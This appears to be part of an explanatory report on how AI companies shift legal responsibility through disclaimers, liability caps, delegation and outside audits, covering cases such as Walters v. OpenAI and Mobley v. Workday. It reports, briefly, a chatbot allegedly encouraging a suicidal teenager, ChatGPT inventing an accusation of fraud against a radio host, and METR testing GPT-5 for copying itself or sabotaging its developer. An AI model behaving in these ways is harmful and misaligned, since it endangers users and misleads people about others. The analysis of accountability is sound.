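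Pandit and colleagues recommend that companies write separate terms for consumers, describe the features and quality customers are paying for, and state how much control they have over outputs. They want consumer authorities to investigate whether people can meet the responsibilities the terms give them. They suggest that where people cannot, legislators may need to limit how much liability a company can pass on. The last proposal matters most, because clearer wording would not give users more control over the model.

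### The case for disclaimers

Chatbots make mistakes, and a company that says so is being honest about its product. Users also know what they need an answer for, which the company usually does not. A question about a drug dose may come from a novelist or from the parent of a sick child, and the parent has far more reason to check the answer.

If a free chatbot's owner had to pay for every loss that resulted from a wrong answer about tax, it would have to charge like an accountant or refuse tax questions. Either change would most hurt people who cannot afford an accountant. Anthropic tells users in its terms that it would not offer the service under them without the limits on its liability.

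OpenAI's European terms are some evidence against that argument. The company promises European consumers "reasonable skill and care", lets them sue in their local courts, and applies the $100 cap and the indemnity only to business use. It still tells them not to treat output as their sole source of truth. So a large provider can offer consumers a chatbot without a fixed cap on liability, at least in a region where courts usually award less than American juries do.

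The argument from cost also fits some harms better than others. Many users can absorb a small financial loss or avoid it by checking. A no-reliance clause matters little when a chatbot allegedly encouraged a suicidal teenager, because the complaint is about the encouragement, not about a fact he failed to verify.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The clearest example of a chatbot warning helping to protect a company in court is a defamation case in Georgia. Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI over a statement ChatGPT made to a journalist. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in an unrelated lawsuit. ChatGPT replied, falsely, that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement.

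In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, ending the case without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that she ruled on three grounds. The warnings mattered most to the first. Under Georgia law, a claimant must show that people could reasonably understand the statement as describing actual facts, and Cason found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have. She noted in her order that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him about inaccurate information, as quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025).

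The journalist had other reasons for doubt. He already knew about the lawsuit and had seen ChatGPT make mistakes, and within an hour and a half of further research he found that the accusation was untrue. Even Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, attributes the result both to the company's warnings and to "red flags" in that conversation.

The second ground was fault. As a public figure, Walters had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025), he could not have met that standard even if a reader had believed the accusation. The third ground was that he had no recoverable damages.

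OpenAI would therefore probably have beaten Walters without the warnings. A private person would not always have to meet the same test of malice, and would have a stronger claim if a reader had believed the accusation and acted on it. The warning may also not reach later readers. Someone who copies a chatbot's answer into an email usually leaves out the disclaimer, so the recipient has no reason to discount the answer.

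### People who never agreed

The warning counted against Walters even though someone else was using ChatGPT, because it affected how a reader would understand the chatbot's output. A liability cap or an arbitration clause, by contrast, depends on agreement, and many people harmed by chatbots have not agreed to anything.

After a death, relatives often bring two kinds of claim. One belonged to the person who died and passes to the estate, usually along with any contract terms that limited it. The other is for the relatives' own loss, and they can argue that they never agreed to those terms. American courts disagree about whether an arbitration clause covers this second claim. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, which further complicates cases like that of Adam Raine, who was 16.

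Someone injured by a stranger who used a chatbot is not a party to the stranger's contract with the company, but may have accepted the same terms when using the chatbot themselves. OpenAI's arbitration clause covers "any claims arising out of or relating to these Terms or our Services". OpenAI could try to apply that clause to an injured person who once used ChatGPT to plan a holiday. A court might well refuse, because few people would expect a clause about their own account to cover an attack by someone else.

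### Clauses that the law overrides

Consumer law can void a clause even if the consumer accepted it. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that restrict a consumer's rights when a service performs badly or limit liability for death or injury.

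Pandit and colleagues consider the lack of any quality commitment in the six companies' terms potentially unfair. They call DeepSeek's clause, which applied only Chinese law to its European customers, unfair outright. A court would have to examine each clause in context and take account of national law, which the researchers did not consider.

Companies prepare for such rulings by writing a clause that limits their liability only as far as the law permits. A lawyer can work out which parts of the clause are enforceable, but most customers cannot, as Pandit and colleagues point out. Some customers may believe a void clause and give up rights they still have, which can save the company money.

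Article 15 of the EU's new Product Liability Directive bars a company from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability under the directive to an injured person. The 1985 directive had a similar ban, but lawyers disagreed about whether that directive covered software. The new one expressly does, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

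The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and some data. A customer in Moffatt's position, who lost only money, would have to use other laws. The directive also does not treat information as a product, so companies may argue that a chatbot's dangerous advice was information, not a software defect. Claimants can reply that the fault lay in the system that generated the advice.

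### Warnings, marketing and behaviour

A company weakens its warning if it advertises the product for the uses it warns against. Microsoft told users in its October 2025 terms that Copilot was "for entertainment purposes only", but the same document had rules for shopping through Copilot and letting it carry out tasks. According to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*, Microsoft called the phrase "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion and promised to change it. Microsoft would struggle to argue in court that users were careless to ignore a description it considers out of date.

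In October 2026 Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT misled consumers and that the company failed to protect children, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026). A state enforcing its own consumer law is not a party to the user's contract, so the arbitration clause and the liability cap give OpenAI little protection against such a suit.

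An accurate warning does little good unless people act on it. Earlier studies cited by Pandit and colleagues found that consumers tend not to read terms of service, so a no-reliance clause alone probably changes behaviour very little. People are more likely to see a notice on the chat screen, but because it appears beside good and bad answers alike, it does not help them tell which to check. A message that the chatbot could not open a particular document would be much more useful.

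Companies have less reason to write a specific warning if their main concern is blame, because it covers only the error it describes, while a general disclaimer covers every possible error. But a developer can show different warnings to different users and measure which ones lead them to check the chatbot's answers. If it has never tried this, its warning is weaker evidence that it took reasonable care.

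## Outside auditors and other ways of handing over responsibility

Disclaimers and liability caps move risk to the customer. A company can also move responsibility to another organisation by giving it part of the work or hiring it to check the work. Both are agency strategies in Hood's sense, and they let the company say it relied on experts.

Relying on experts is often sensible. A hospital may get more accurate results by sending blood samples to a specialist laboratory than by testing them itself. Relying on an AI supplier becomes a problem when the buyer says the supplier's software made a decision and the supplier says the buyer made it.

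### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer turned him down. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for race, age and disability discrimination.

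Workday replied that it was a software vendor, so the federal laws on job discrimination did not apply to it. Those laws cover employers, but they define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could be liable as an agent if its customers had delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged this, partly because of the rejections he received in the middle of the night. She rejected his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, since he had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers.

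At the hearing, Lin had tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know what it does. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know in order to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were exempt too, apparently nobody would be liable. Lin wrote that companies could then escape liability "by saying that function has been handed over to someone else". In her view, it made no difference whether a person or a program did the screening.

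Lin also wrote that an employer cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating hiring, so agent liability adds a defendant without releasing the employer. That fits each party's ability to prevent harm. An employer can switch a feature off or overrule a recommendation, but Workday is much better placed to test how its software treats applicants across thousands of employers. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

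In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang counts a vendor as an agent if its software takes part in the decision, but not if it only supplies, say, a database with no scoring. Control is a problem for this theory because an agent normally works under the control of whoever appointed it, and employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang answers that employers can still reconfigure features, override results or end the contract, and that the law requires only a right of control, even if nobody uses it. Workday relies on some of the same facts to argue that its customers are in charge.

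The case has survived several attempts to end it, although no court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. The claims of intentional discrimination were dismissed in 2024, but the claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whatever its purpose, went ahead. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join a collective age claim. In June 2026 she mostly refused to dismiss the latest version of the suit, as reported in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She let Mobley's side argue that the software picks up signs of illness or disability, such as gaps in employment history.

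On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want. Workday still calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

Workday's better argument now is about causation. It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people in the collective. If the software never scored an applicant, it cannot have caused that applicant's rejection. Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker evidence. People who got the job had little reason to join the lawsuit,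 so rejections among those who did join cannot show whether the software made rejection more likely.

### Does delegation reduce blame?

Workday's argument has not yet freed it from the lawsuit. The best evidence on whether delegation works better on public opinion than in court comes from governments.

Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007), in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, compared two exam failures. In Scotland in 2000, 16,748 school-leavers had missing or incomplete results. In England in 2002, a dispute over grading standards ended with 1,945 candidates receiving higher overall grades. English ministers had more organisations to blame, because England had several exam boards with a regulator above them, while Scotland had a single exam authority.

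The researchers followed coverage of each episode in six newspapers for about 100 days. They rated 431 stories about Scotland and 231 about England for how much blame they expressed, and used a time-series model to estimate whether ministers' responses changed the level of blame the next day.

The English ministers fared worse than the Scottish ones, the opposite of what we would expect if delegation protects ministers. Estelle Morris, the English education secretary, sacked the head of the regulator on day 45, and he publicly attacked her in response. She resigned on day 71. No Scottish minister resigned, although the education minister moved to another post on day 82.

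The daily figures support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Neither the sacking nor a statement six days later blaming the regulator had a detectable effect on the next day's coverage. Blame fell significantly after five other English responses, four of which included a remedy or something like it. But three of the four also included a denial, and in one of them Morris blamed the regulator too. None of the Scottish responses had a detectable effect. Hood and colleagues acknowledge that, with only two cases, the ministers' personalities could explain much of the difference.

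James, Jilke, Petersen and Van de Walle tested the idea with a survey experiment, *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (2016). They told 1,000 people about badly maintained streets in England and randomly varied who they said managed the work. One group was told that local politicians did, another that a unit inside the council did, and a third that a private firm did under contract. A fourth group wasn't told who managed it. People blamed politicians less when a council unit was in charge than when the politicians were. Hiring a private firm made no detectable difference.

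Both studies examined delegation by public bodies, not companies, and voters may expect more of a council than customers expect of a software firm. Neither looked at auditors. Still, the results give an AI company little reason to assume that the public will blame its contractor instead.

### The case for outside audits and the worry about them

In a third-party audit, the company still does the work itself and an outsider checks it. Employees who want a product to launch on time may not look hard for faults, and those who find one may keep quiet. An outside auditor has less to lose by reporting a fault. If the auditor publishes it, the company can no longer say it did not know, and the next person harmed can use the report as evidence.

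There is some evidence that publishing audit results leads companies to improve their products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini retested the products for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the error rate for those women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group. The audited companies might have improved anyway, but their lower error rates suggest that being named in public mattered.

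Nobody had hired those researchers, and they needed no permission to publish. A company that commissions its own audit can choose an agreeable auditor, limit the questions, and withhold an unfavorable report or cite a favorable one as proof of care. For instance, a developer might pay a firm to test only whether its chatbot helps people make weapons, then describe the product as "independently audited" when parents ask about suicide.

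The strongest evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from payment alone. AI safety is also harder to measure than emissions, so an auditor who wants to please a company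 has more room to report favorably.

### Three arrangements compared

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord, a set of commitments, on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, but Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it was presented as "morally binding" and that federal legislation could follow. On 3 December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

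Oddly, the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, a month after they hire the auditors who might check them. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House also described the controls as a way to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. An audit confined to that danger, serious as it is, would reveal almost nothing about a chatbot's conversations with a teenager.

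METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. METR had the model for several weeks before release, could read the model's written reasoning, and got OpenAI's answers to a checklist of background questions. It concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, copying itself or sabotaging its developer. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because it drew on confidential information, but readers don't know whether this requirement changed anything.

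New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using some hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year.

| | White House Accord | METR's GPT-5 evaluation | New York City's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The AI company | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | The employer or the software vendor |
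| Who pays | The AI company | METR took no fee | The employer or the vendor |
| Access | Not part of the dated commitments | Early access to the model, its reasoning and some confidential information | Data on how the tool scored or selected people |
| Who sees the report | No dated commitment to publish | The public, after OpenAI's approval | The public sees a summary |
| Legal effect | None | None | No audit, no use of the tool; applicants can still sue for discrimination |

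Any of the six companies could improve on the Accord's terms by letting its auditor publish without permission. President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If auditors also reported to that board, a company would find it harder to hide a bad result.

### New York City's audit law in practice

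An auditor under Local Law 144 calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the number in court.

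Few employers publish audit reports or the notices that the law requires them to give applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or heavily influence human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that claims people make the real decisions can treat itself as exempt from publishing an audit. Workday makes much the same claim about its customers.

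Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and heard that auditors struggled to get data and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

Violations can cost up to $1,500 each per day, as Mills notes, but fines are unlikely to deter companies if the city does not look for violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one that was not complying. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The city had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that software screened them.

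The law has still produced some public data that would not otherwise exist. Its main weakness is that the companies decide whether it applies to them, and better auditors alone would not fix that weakness.

### What an audit should count for in court

A company accused of negligence can offer an audit as evidence that it took reasonable care. That is fair if the auditor examined the danger that led to the harm, in the version of the system people were using, and if the company fixed what the auditor found. An audit matters less in a claim that the product was defective, because a product can be defective even if its maker was careful. An unfavorable report can hurt the company in either kind of case, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer a narrow audit or none.

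In the rulings on Air Canada, Character.AI, OpenAI and Workday described so far, no company escaped liability by pointing to an outside auditor. Claims Journal reports that Workday says its own testing confirms that its tools "do not harm protected groups". A company's account of its own tests is weaker evidence than an outsider's, but a court can examine either.

California's Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed letting private bodies licensed by the state certify AI developers. Certified developers would get legal protection when someone sued them over an injury or damaged property. The bill did not become law that year.

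There are reasonable arguments for the idea. Juries are poorly placed to judge how a model should have been tested, and a specialist body could update its standards faster than a legislature. Developers might accept strict standards in return for legal certainty. But if developers can choose their certifier, certifiers have a reason to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat were.

If a certificate gives an AI company a complete defence, an injured person loses even after proving that the certifier missed an obvious fault. If it creates only a presumption that the company took reasonable care, they can still win by showing what the certifier missed, though few could afford the experts needed to do it.

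An audit adds accountability when the auditor is free to report bad news and the company still has to answer for the harm. If people stop investigating once the company has a certificate, the audit has replaced accountability. For a chatbot, the outcome could depend on the length of the test. An auditor who asked ChatGPT single questions about suicide might see it recommend a helpline every time, but would learn nothing about how it behaves after months of conversation with the same teenager.
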